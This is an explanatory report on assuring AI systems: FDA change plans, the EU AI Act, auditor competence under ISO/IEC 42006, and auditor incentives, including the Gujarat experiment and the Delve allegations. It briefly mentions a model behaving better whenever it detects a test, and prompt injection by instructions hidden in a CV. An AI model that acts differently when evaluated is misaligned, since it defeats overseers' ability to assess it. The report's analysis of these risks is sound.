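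One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. The FDA doesn't specify the figures, so suppose the original catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows the new version to be at most 3 percentage points worse. The new version has to produce significantly fewer false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate has to stay above 87%. If it catches 1,790 of 2,000 emergencies (89.5%), the interval starts at about 88% and the update passes. If it catches 179 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval starts at about 85%, so the update fails.

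The maker must compare the new version with both the original device and the latest version, to prevent a slow decline. If each update only had to come within 3 points of the one before, ten updates could take the detection rate from 90% to 60%. If an update fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the maker records the result and does not release the update.

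The FDA's examples also show where a plan ends.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on more phones with good enough cameras | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or directly by patients |
| Feeding-tube checker | Better detection, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |
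| Ventilator adviser | Better settings for a named group of patients | The same improvement, checked against a different reference standard from the planned one |

After retraining, the monitor gains an unplanned ability to predict instability, and the maker happens to notice it. The plan has no method for testing predictions, so the maker cannot advertise them under it. This rule is sensible once somebody has found an unexpected ability, but the planned tests might not have revealed this one.

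If a maker departs from an authorised plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized or seek an injunction.

### How often makers use change plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

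Other counts are higher, but by any of these counts most AI devices have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025. These add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the researchers must have counted differently. The radiology study had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and its individual summaries for 9 of 34 devices, which may explain part of the gap.

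There is very little evidence on whether plans lead to better care. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, made under a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original and do no worse in subgroups of patients. This shows that a maker can carry out such a plan, but one update gives little evidence about the effect on care. Researchers would struggle to measure that effect at present. A study reported in HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) found that only 3 of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity", which is true only if the updates would have improved the devices.

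### Narrow classifiers and general models

Advance approval works well for the monitor because its maker can list nearly everything that matters about it. The monitor has one job and two main measures of success, and hospital staff soon learn whether a patient really was unstable.

A new version of a general model can change in any of thousands of tasks, and passing tests on fifty of them reveals little about the rest. Adding tests to the plan also makes a good version more likely to fail at least one by chance. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one and, because samples vary, has a 90% chance of passing each test. It would pass two independent tests 81% of the time, but all fifty only about 0.5% of the time. To pass reliably, the maker would need much larger samples or looser limits.

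The updates also differ in purpose. Developers often release a general model because it can do something new, whereas the FDA's plans keep a device within its intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan is not permission for "unrestricted model replacement". A maker that builds a device on another company's model also cannot describe how that company will retrain that model.

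*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the FDA had authorised no generative AI device, meaning one that produces text or other content. In August the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks how device makers should detect changes to a supplier's model. The options for controlling changes range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA approval before each change. The agency also suggests that model developers could file confidential information with it for device makers to cite.

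Limiting a general model to a narrow job restores much of the advantage. The shop could decide in advance to accept a supplier's new model for refunds if the model makes no more than a set number of errors on a few thousand past cases and gets no new permissions. That plan would not cover using the same model to answer medical questions.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, and its duties for those systems apply from 2 December 2027. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) quotes the Act's definition, under which a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters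 the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

The Act differs from the FDA's system mainly in who judges the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under the Act, the provider usually does its own assessment, so it can write the plan, approve it and later decide whether a change falls within it. A market authority may disagree, but probably only after the change has reached the public.

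*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) identifies a gap in both systems. Each lets a provider describe future versions, but neither explicitly requires the provider to report how often the planned retraining produces a bad model. The FDA's test at least catches a bad version before release if it covers the fault.

Slow change is harder to classify. An agent that stores memories of past conversations may behave differently after six months without being retrained. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Commission has not said whether such drift counts as foreseen. The draft of EN 18286 would let a provider treat learning as planned maintenance if it documented the changes and expected performance beforehand, but that is difficult when the memories depend on what users say.

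One way around the problem is to limit what can change, as *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes for agents that help assess credit. The agent may alter only the software around the model, using a fixed set of edits and a fixed rule for accepting them, so the provider can describe in advance every version that could result. This seems to fit the Act's wording well, though no authority has endorsed it.

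A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so companies may also choose methods that let them argue they have not done so. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a business using such a system might steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning for this reason, even when the effect is the same. A proposal by Hacker and Holweg, described in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), would help that business, because it classes system prompts as insubstantial and reinforcement learning from feedback as substantial. The Act's own test, which looks at the effect on compliance, is better, but applying it requires measuring the effect of each new prompt.

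### Monitoring and the end of a certificate

The other remedy is to keep measuring the system while it is in use. The FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device at first in return for stronger monitoring later. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the agency has offered this exchange before but, in the writers' experience, has been reluctant to make it.

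Software can easily record which model version is running, which tools it calls, how much money it pays out and how often a person overrules it. It can also ask the model the same few hundred questions every night. This is probably the best way to notice a large change that a supplier has not announced, though so few questions would probably miss a small one.

Monitoring software can count wrong answers only if someone finds out the right ones. The shop's monitor can show that refunds for broken vases have doubled, but not whether the vases were broken. Companies increasingly use a second AI model as a judge to grade the answers, but the judge can also be wrong or change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used such judges. In 13 of them, no human expert checked the judge. The FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard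 for how accurate a judge must be. A company can at least detect changes in the judge by having it regularly regrade a set of answers that people have already marked and checking whether its grades shift.

Monitoring is useful only if a bad reading has consequences, so before signing a result, the assessor should name the events that would make it invalid. For a product assessment, these should include new weights, prompts, tools or suppliers that have not passed the agreed tests, an error rate above the agreed limit, and a substantial share of use for purposes that nobody assessed. They should also include any serious incident that the tests should have caught, because it casts doubt on the tests. Proposals for "living" assessments of frontier developers are based on the same idea.

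Suspending a certificate until the system is retested is usually better than cancelling it. If a vendor could lose its certificate for correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt, it would have a reason to hide the correction or leave the mistake alone. Minor edits could go ahead after an automatic test, as under an FDA plan. A management-system certificate should stay valid when the company releases a new model, but the certifier should suspend it if the company releases models without the tests its own process requires.

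## Whether auditors are competent to assess AI

A certifier can act on an inadequate test only if its auditors recognise it as inadequate. Suppose the company that sells hiring software shows them the bias test for its latest release. The company ran 400 past applications through the software, 360 from younger people and 40 from older ones. The software shortlisted 30% of the younger applicants and 20% of the older ones. The company's criterion was that the difference must not be statistically significant. It wasn't, so the responsible manager signed off on the release.

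An auditor who compares the result with the criterion will pass it. A statistician would object that 40 older applicants are far too few, because with groups of this size, a real gap of ten percentage points has less than a one-in-three chance of producing a significant result. The company would need about 240 older applicants to raise that chance to 80%.

Statistics is only one of the skills the auditors need.

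| Skill | A question it helps to answer about the hiring software |
|---|---|
| Statistics | Were there enough older applicants to detect a gap? |
| Test design | Do the test applications resemble the ones that customers receive? |
| Machine-learning engineering | Had the model already seen the test applications in training? |
| Security | Can an applicant hide an instruction in a CV? |
| Knowledge of recruitment | Would a good recruiter have rejected the same people? |
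| Audit method | Does the record belong to the release that the company sold? |

Management-system auditors train mainly for the last question. They learn to interview staff, sample records and compare what they find with a requirement. Accountants learn this too and usually know more about sampling, but they mostly use it to check whether people followed a rule. A code reviewer could answer the security question and might also find errors in the test script, such as counting everyone with no recorded age as young. None of these professions normally teaches its members about recruitment or how to measure a model's behaviour.

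### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, in July 2025. India's accreditation body reproduces its clauses in a form for certifiers, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree
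- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full audits, in the past five years, on management systems of any kind

The phrase "related to AI systems" seems broad enough to include someone who has bought AI tools but never built or tested one.

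The standard also requires each auditor to be able to apply knowledge of AI and to know the risks of the client's business sector. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, data quality, bias and impact assessment. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system responsible, which is demanding if certifiers take it seriously.

No clause in the standard requires anyone to show that they can design a test or work out how many cases it needs. The standard does list "data science", so a certifier could reasonably expect its auditors to know statistics. But each certifier decides how much its auditors must know, and two accredited certifiers could set very different levels.

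An audit leader normally needs experience from three earlier ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits can count instead. An exception like this was probably unavoidable, since a new standard has no experienced auditors, but it means some leaders are learning about AI audits while running them.

The standard limits what a certificate can be taken to mean. Every certificate must state, as Auditdata's does, that it does not authorise the labelling of products. Under the general rules for certifiers, which NABCB reproduces alongside the new clauses, a management-system audit is not a legal compliance audit. The audit report must also warn that the auditors examined only a sample of the available information.

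Before the audit, the client can say that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material, and must refuse to start if it can't. This decision takes technical skill. An auditor who wouldn't know what to look for in the hiring company's data may be too willing to do without it.

### How long an audit lasts

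A skilled auditor also needs enough time. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time, as the preview published by ISO (2025) shows. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives figures that the firm attributes to the standard. The figures depend on the client's role and how many people work on its AI.

| People working on AI | Days for a company that only uses AI | Days for an AI producer | Days for a company with several roles |
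|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

If eight people produce the hiring software, the auditors have five days, or 40 working hours. That is about an hour for each of the 38 controls, and the auditors must also cover the standard's main clauses and write the report in that time. In an hour, an auditor can read the procedure for bias tests, find a record and ask who approved it, but probably can't investigate how the company chose its test applications.

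METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which was too little time to read all the transcripts of a single incident themselves. A routine certification audit has a much easier aim, but anyone could examine only a small part of a model's behaviour in that time.

Headcount is a sensible starting point for deciding how long a management system audit should take, because a larger team has more people to interview and more records to sample. But it is a poor guide to the risk from a model, since eight people can run software that ranks a million job applicants. The general rules tell certifiers to consider the risks of a client's products when they set the audit time, so a certifier could add days for the hiring software.

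### Who checks the certifiers

Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers, and certifiers select, train and monitor their own auditors. Sigman, whose employer Schellman has been through the process, says the accreditation body reviews a certifier's procedures and the competence of its teams, and watches it carry out an audit. The body repeats these checks every year.

The review of procedures is largely a checklist audit. On NABCB's form, the certifier lists which of its documents covers each requirement, and an assessor enters yes or no and can add comments. Watching an audit is more informative, because the assessor can see whether the auditors ask good follow-up questions. But the assessor sees only a few of a certifier's audits, and needs to know enough about AI to notice when the auditors miss a question they should have asked.

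Accreditation bodies have had to acquire knowledge of AI themselves. Britain's UKAS set up a technical committee to define good practice in AI certification and contracted specialists. In September 2025 it was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation and 12 more had applied.

BSI was the first of them to succeed, on 17 November 2025, almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. It already had accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body (BSI, 2025), and it added one from ANAB, the American body, in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). MHM Advisory was Canada's first, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025). Italy's accreditation body has approved Bureau Veritas, according to the company's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

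There seems to be no public worldwide count of certifiers accredited for AI. They are probably still a small fraction of the 7,513 accredited management-system certifiers that IAF (2025), the global association of accreditation bodies, counted at the end of 2024.

Some certifiers qualified much faster than BSI did with UKAS. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its accredited certificate 11 months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out and eight months before ISO/IEC 42006, so the certifier and its accreditation body had no published international standard for AI auditors' competence. ANAB now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements. Sigman also recalls that one organisation claimed, before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was out, to be the first with a certificate.

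Neither the review of documents nor the watched audit measures how often auditors reach the right conclusion. Accreditation bodies could measure this by giving several certifiers the same records with planted faults, such as the test with 40 older applicants, and counting how many each one finds. Testing laboratories already do something similar when an organiser sends them all the same sample and compares their results. This would cost more than a form, but it would show whether the certifiers' different standards of knowledge affect how many faults they find.

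### The firms that moved into AI

A 2024 UK government study, cited in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), found 524 firms in Britain that supply AI assurance, of which only 84 specialise in it. *Open Veins* also cites a 2022 survey of the field, which found that only 37% of people who identified themselves as practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. The survey is old, and some of those who had not taken part may have been researchers or advisers, but it suggests that people were entering the field faster than they were gaining experience.

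Of the auditors moving into AI, information-security certifiers had to adapt the least. DQS (2026) describes its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 as an addition to its certifications in "information security and emerging technologies". ControlCase received the same accreditation in August 2026. These firms already conduct two-stage audits, sample records and return each year. For AI, they add questions about data governance, bias, transparency and human oversight, which Sigman lists as the main differences between the AI standard and ISO/IEC 27001. The method changes very little, which helps to explain how a certifier could be ready within a year.

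Accounting firms have also entered the market. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification* (2025) presents KPMG Switzerland as a certification body for AI management systems. In that role, the firm follows the rules for certification bodies and issues a certificate rather than the signed opinion of a SOC 2 report. Its experience of testing controls over a long period could be useful, but a certificate would show a buyer little of it.

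A firm that reviews smart contracts would work very differently, because its staff examine the product and try to break it. They would be good at checking the code around the shop's refund agent, including the daily limit on payments, but they would have to learn how to assess the model's decisions, since they can't read its weights the way they read a contract's code. Experience with smart contracts doesn't guarantee quality either, because most of the evidence that such audits prevent hacks concerns the leading firms.

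### Professional standards

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government promised to make AI assurance more of a profession. According to UKAS, the plans are for professional standards, better skills frameworks, more information sharing and a fund for innovation in assurance.

The government had noted a lack of accredited certificates of competence. This began to change on 18 August 2026, when UKAS accredited PECB to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). TRECCERT has a similar accreditation from ANAB for its lead-auditor certificate. Employers can now ask for a certificate from an issuer that an outside body has checked.

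Both credentials are for work with ISO/IEC 42001, so they fill only part of the gap. ISO/IEC 42006 requires 24 hours of training, or three working days, which must cover how to audit an AI management system and how to manage the audit. Someone with a background in information security could learn that in three days, but would be unlikely to learn statistics or machine learning as well. The rules assume that auditors bring technical knowledge from earlier work, and the minimum they require for AI is one year.

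A credential for people who test the AI systems themselves would be harder to create. An examiner can test accountants on standards that their whole profession shares, but experts agree much less about what a competent tester of AI systems should do.

### Twenty-eight approaches and 33 qualities

Davis and colleagues reviewed research on system integration audits, which examine how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings, and found little agreement. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection, which gave them 4,259 documents. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, three reviewers screened the rest and kept the 58 that involved an audit of an AI system and looked beyond the model.

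About two-thirds of the 58 documents propose or outline an audit approach rather than apply an existing one. The proposals include more than 28 approaches, from scorecards and simulations to mobile apps. Across all the documents, the audits assess 33 qualities, such as accuracy, fairness and trust. A typical document covers seven, and one lists 18. Fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard or certification.

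More than half of the documents never use the word "auditor". Those that do often leave out the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. In about 40% of the documents, the system's users lead the audit by reporting faults they notice. Nearly three-quarters of the documents take an internal approach to auditing, partly because only insiders have access to the data and the model.

Davis and colleagues explain that an integration audit in aviation has an independent auditor, follows a standard, and tests the whole system for system-level faults. The 58 documents meet the last condition, because the reviewers selected them for it, but mostly fail the other two. Davis and colleagues conclude that this work resembles evaluation more than audit. Some of it doesn't evaluate the system at all. For example, one paper claims to audit systems for diagnosing skin cancer but measures only how well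 the models classify images.

Readers of an audit can look up the requirements and check whether the auditor applied them correctly. That check is much weaker if the auditor also invented the requirements. An evaluation can be excellent and still leave its readers unable to tell whether another competent person would have reached the same conclusion. A researcher who measures bias in hiring software with a new method should therefore call the work an evaluation. That name doesn't make the work less useful.

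The review doesn't show that practising auditors work this way. Davis and colleagues left out ISO and IEEE standards and searched mainly academic databases, and academic authors have good reason to propose something new. The search also predates ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers do share a method, but they use it to audit the management system, so it doesn't settle how to test the AI itself.

### Whether a mixed team is enough

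Few people have all six of the skills the hiring software calls for, and it may be unreasonable to expect them to. A note in ISO/IEC 42006 states that one person may not have all the competence an audit needs, and it allows a certifier to assemble a team that does. Hospitals offer a good model. Davis and colleagues cite an account of a radiology audit in which a radiologist and a data scientist sit together for hours and read every case the AI got wrong. The data scientist can explain why the software failed, and the radiologist can judge whether the failure would have harmed the patient.

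Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body accredit organisations based partly on whether they have qualified staff, and that specialists without accreditation take limited roles such as technical analysis. This would let a good machine-learning engineer contribute without first becoming an auditor. They also warn that auditors could face liability far larger than their fees, which may discourage the small firms where many specialists work.

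Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not outsource an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to another organisation, but it may contract individual auditors and experts, including another company's employees. It could therefore contract a statistician who works for a testing laboratory, but could not outsource the audit to the laboratory. Technical experts work under an auditor's direction and may not act as auditors.

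The general rules exclude an expert's time from the required audit days, but the wording of ISO/IEC 42006 appears to include it. If it counts, a certifier that brings a statistician for one day of a five-day audit has only four days left for everything else.

Mixed teams can also blur responsibility. About two-thirds of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed describe joint audits, and it is often unclear who leads them and who is responsible for the result. Certification avoids this by naming a team leader, but the leader must still recognize when a problem needs an expert, such as a statistician when the data include only 40 older applicants, and know how to use the expert's answer.

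Suppose the certifier does include a statistician, who points out that the bias test was too small. The auditors can record a nonconformity only against a specific requirement, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum number of applicants. They could still argue that the company broke the standard's requirement to use measurement methods that give valid results. Without the statistician, they would probably have missed the problem. Even then, they could not tell the company to test 240 older applicants, because certifiers may not recommend specific solutions.

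## Who pays the auditor and what that does to the result

A certifier that brings a statistician to the hiring-software audit also takes a commercial risk. If the auditors record a nonconformity because the bias test was too small, the vendor may have to spend weeks repeating the test. A competing certifier without a statistician would probably have accepted the original test, and the vendor can hire that competitor next time.

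### Why leniency pays

The vendor chooses its certifier and pays the fee. The people who need a strict audit are the vendor's customers, but they usually see only a badge on a website, which looks the same however thorough the audit was. A lenient certifier therefore gives the vendor the same sales benefit as a strict one with less trouble, so strict certifiers lose clients. Lenient certifiers are seldom found out, because hardly anyone repeats their work and most failures of AI systems leave no public record.

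Suppose a certifier would earn $60,000 from a client over three years, and reporting an awkward finding carries a 30% chance of losing that client. Reporting it would then cost the certifier $18,000 on average. If a certifier that leaves the finding out has a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1.8 million to outweigh that cost, compared with $90,000 if the chance is 20%.

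Most auditors don't make this calculation, and many would report the finding anyway. But a certifier can become lenient without anyone deciding to lie, for example by hiring cheaper auditors or resolving every doubt in the client's favor. Credit ratings offer some evidence of this effect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

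Concern for their reputation should discourage auditors from being lenient with the clients who pay them, but the effect is weak if customers forget failures quickly. Even the leading smart-contract auditors, whose failures are public, had no significant loss of market share six months after a client was hacked.

### Trust seals and adverse selection

A certificate that is easy to get also affects which companies apply. A well-known vendor with satisfied customers gains little from certification, while an unknown vendor with a weak product may gain a lot. Certified vendors can then be worse than average, even though certification didn't make them worse. Economists call this adverse selection, as when people who expect to need insurance are the keenest to buy it.

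Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, measured this for seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman used data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each web form its own email address, counted the junk mail that arrived, and installed downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman then compared the results with the membership lists of two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine.

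| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. TRUSTe's seal was more common on the untrustworthy sites, 0.38% of which had it, compared with about 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

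TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right. Suppose 8 of 100 applicants are untrustworthy and the certifier rejects 12, including 3 of the untrustworthy ones. Then 5 of the 88 certified sites are untrustworthy, or 5.7%, which is still more than twice the rate among sites that never applied.

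A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test whether sites followed TRUSTe's own rules. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still deserve the seal, because the rules did not forbid it. Edelman, who was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that visitors took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. That is a fair criticism of how people read the seal, but it does not show that TRUSTe broke its own rules. Buyers make the same mistake when they take a management-system certificate as a sign of a good product.

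TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied heavily on what they said about themselves. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail. Its members did better than other sites, although only three of them were bad sites, so the difference could be due to chance. But its checks were slow and backlogged, and it had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

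Edelman also traced TRUSTe's membership back to 1998. None of its first 61 members was untrustworthy by the later measurements, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. He suggests that users learn slowly, so good early members build a reputation that worse members later profit from. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for ISO/IEC 42001. Its early holders include some of the best-known companies in computing, so even if less trustworthy companies join later, the first few years of certificates would not show it.

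### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules already looked strict. Audit teams needed a new licence every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An auditor could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report.

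The rules did little good, because the plants still chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone checked the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules:

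- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Towards the end, the engineers also checked some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The table shows the most striking results, which are for dust from boiler chimneys. It gives the share of readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

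| Who took the reading | Plants under the old rules | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor | 73% | 39% |
| The independent engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of plants above the dust limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced this to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table suggests.

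Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come merely from replacing bad firms with good ones.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

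Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even when somebody checks a few readings. If nobody checks, an assigned auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or take a bribe. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the measurements will skip them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

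### A true value for AI audits

The remedy worked in Gujarat because an engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney in the same way. Some AI audits allow a similar check. Suppose an auditor reports that the shop's refund agent makes errors in 1% of 1,000 cases, and a second tester draws another 1,000 cases from the same pool and finds errors in 3%. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so one of them has probably made a mistake.

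This check needs a fixed version of the agent, because otherwise the vendor can say it changed between the two tests. It also needs agreed answers to the cases. Both are practical for refunds, but less so for a chatbot that gives advice on anything.

The surprise visits matter for AI too. Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. A vendor could give its auditor a more careful version of a model than its customers get. A back-checker who uses an ordinary customer account might notice the difference. But if the model behaves better whenever it detects a test, the auditor and the back-checker may agree on the same wrong answer.

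An audit of a management system does not rest on a physical measurement, such as a chimney's emissions, that a second team could repeat. Two honest teams could examine the same records and disagree about whether the company's risk assessment was adequate. Giving certifiers records with planted faults would still expose careless certifiers, but not an error that the whole profession shares.

The Gujarat audit scheme had two other features that most AI certification lacks. First, audits were compulsory, so a plant could not lawfully avoid a strict auditor by skipping the audit, although around 30% of plants in the study submitted no report in a given year. By contrast, a company that dislikes the auditor assigned for a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can go without the certificate. Second, the regulator could act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the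 plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty.

### The allegations against Delve

An anonymous account published in March 2026 might show the incentive problem at its worst. Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies, many of them AI companies, get SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar documents. The account, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleges that the start-up produced fake compliance for hundreds of its customers. The writer claims to work for a former customer and to have investigated with people from several others.

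The story began with a Google spreadsheet that gave access to Delve customers' confidential audit reports, including drafts. According to DeepDelver, the drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions, and the reports were almost identical from one customer to the next. Delve's software also offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened. DeepDelver says that more than 99% of customers over six months used one of two audit firms, which signed whatever Delve prepared.

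IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also describes allegations that some conclusions existed before the examination period had ended, and that some controls passed despite missing evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests.

Delve denies wrongdoing. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says it issues no reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions. Most of the dispute is about facts an investigator could check.

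| Allegation | Delve's answer | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Auditors test independently and are responsible for their opinions | The auditors' own working papers |
| Reports were almost identical | Standard controls and auditors' templates make overlap normal | Whether the test results match as well as the wording |
| Delve supplied fake evidence | The minutes and forms were templates for customers to edit | Whether the meetings took place |
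| Conclusions came before the end of the period | Auditors are responsible for final opinions | The dates on successive drafts |

Delve's point about templates is only partly reasonable. Two small software companies may well have the same 80 controls, described in the same words, and a draft report is not suspicious in itself, since part of it is the company's own description of its system. But the auditor is responsible for the tests and the opinion, and the use of templates does not explain why someone had written a finished conclusion in April about whether a control worked from January to June.

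In the company's later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik concedes more, but does not admit that reports were fake. He apologises to customers and says that Delve grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announces that Delve is removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits, and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. Delve will also make clear that its templates are only starting points, which suggests that some customers had thought otherwise.

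Kaushik also says the source was a malicious attacker who bought Delve's product under false pretences and stole internal data. If that is true, it is a good reason to look for selective quotation, but it does not establish whether the leaked drafts are genuine.

The start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme by 9 April, according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Delve's founders had studied. Co-founder Selin Kocalar called this "parting ways". Hills reports in Villpress that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's head, said the firm had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. The allegations are still contested, according to Hills, and Y Combinator's loss of trust is not a finding about the audits.

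Delve's business model makes the incentive problem worse, even if every auditor in its network did honest work. An ordinary auditor that fails a client risks losing that client, but one that gets its work through a platform risks losing hundreds, because the platform can send them elsewhere. Delve says customers may choose their own auditor, but a busy start-up has little reason to look for a stricter one. By DeepDelver's account, the customer wanted the badge too. DeepDelver's company negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test included, and then adopted policies that its staff knew to be inaccurate, because they had no time to rewrite them.

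### LiteLLM and the limits of blame

The case drew more attention because of LiteLLM, widely used open-source software that lets a program call many companies' AI models in the same way. The company behind it held security certifications obtained through Delve. In March 2026 attackers got in through LiteLLM's software supply chain, the outside tools and components used to build it, and released versions containing code that stole passwords and keys.

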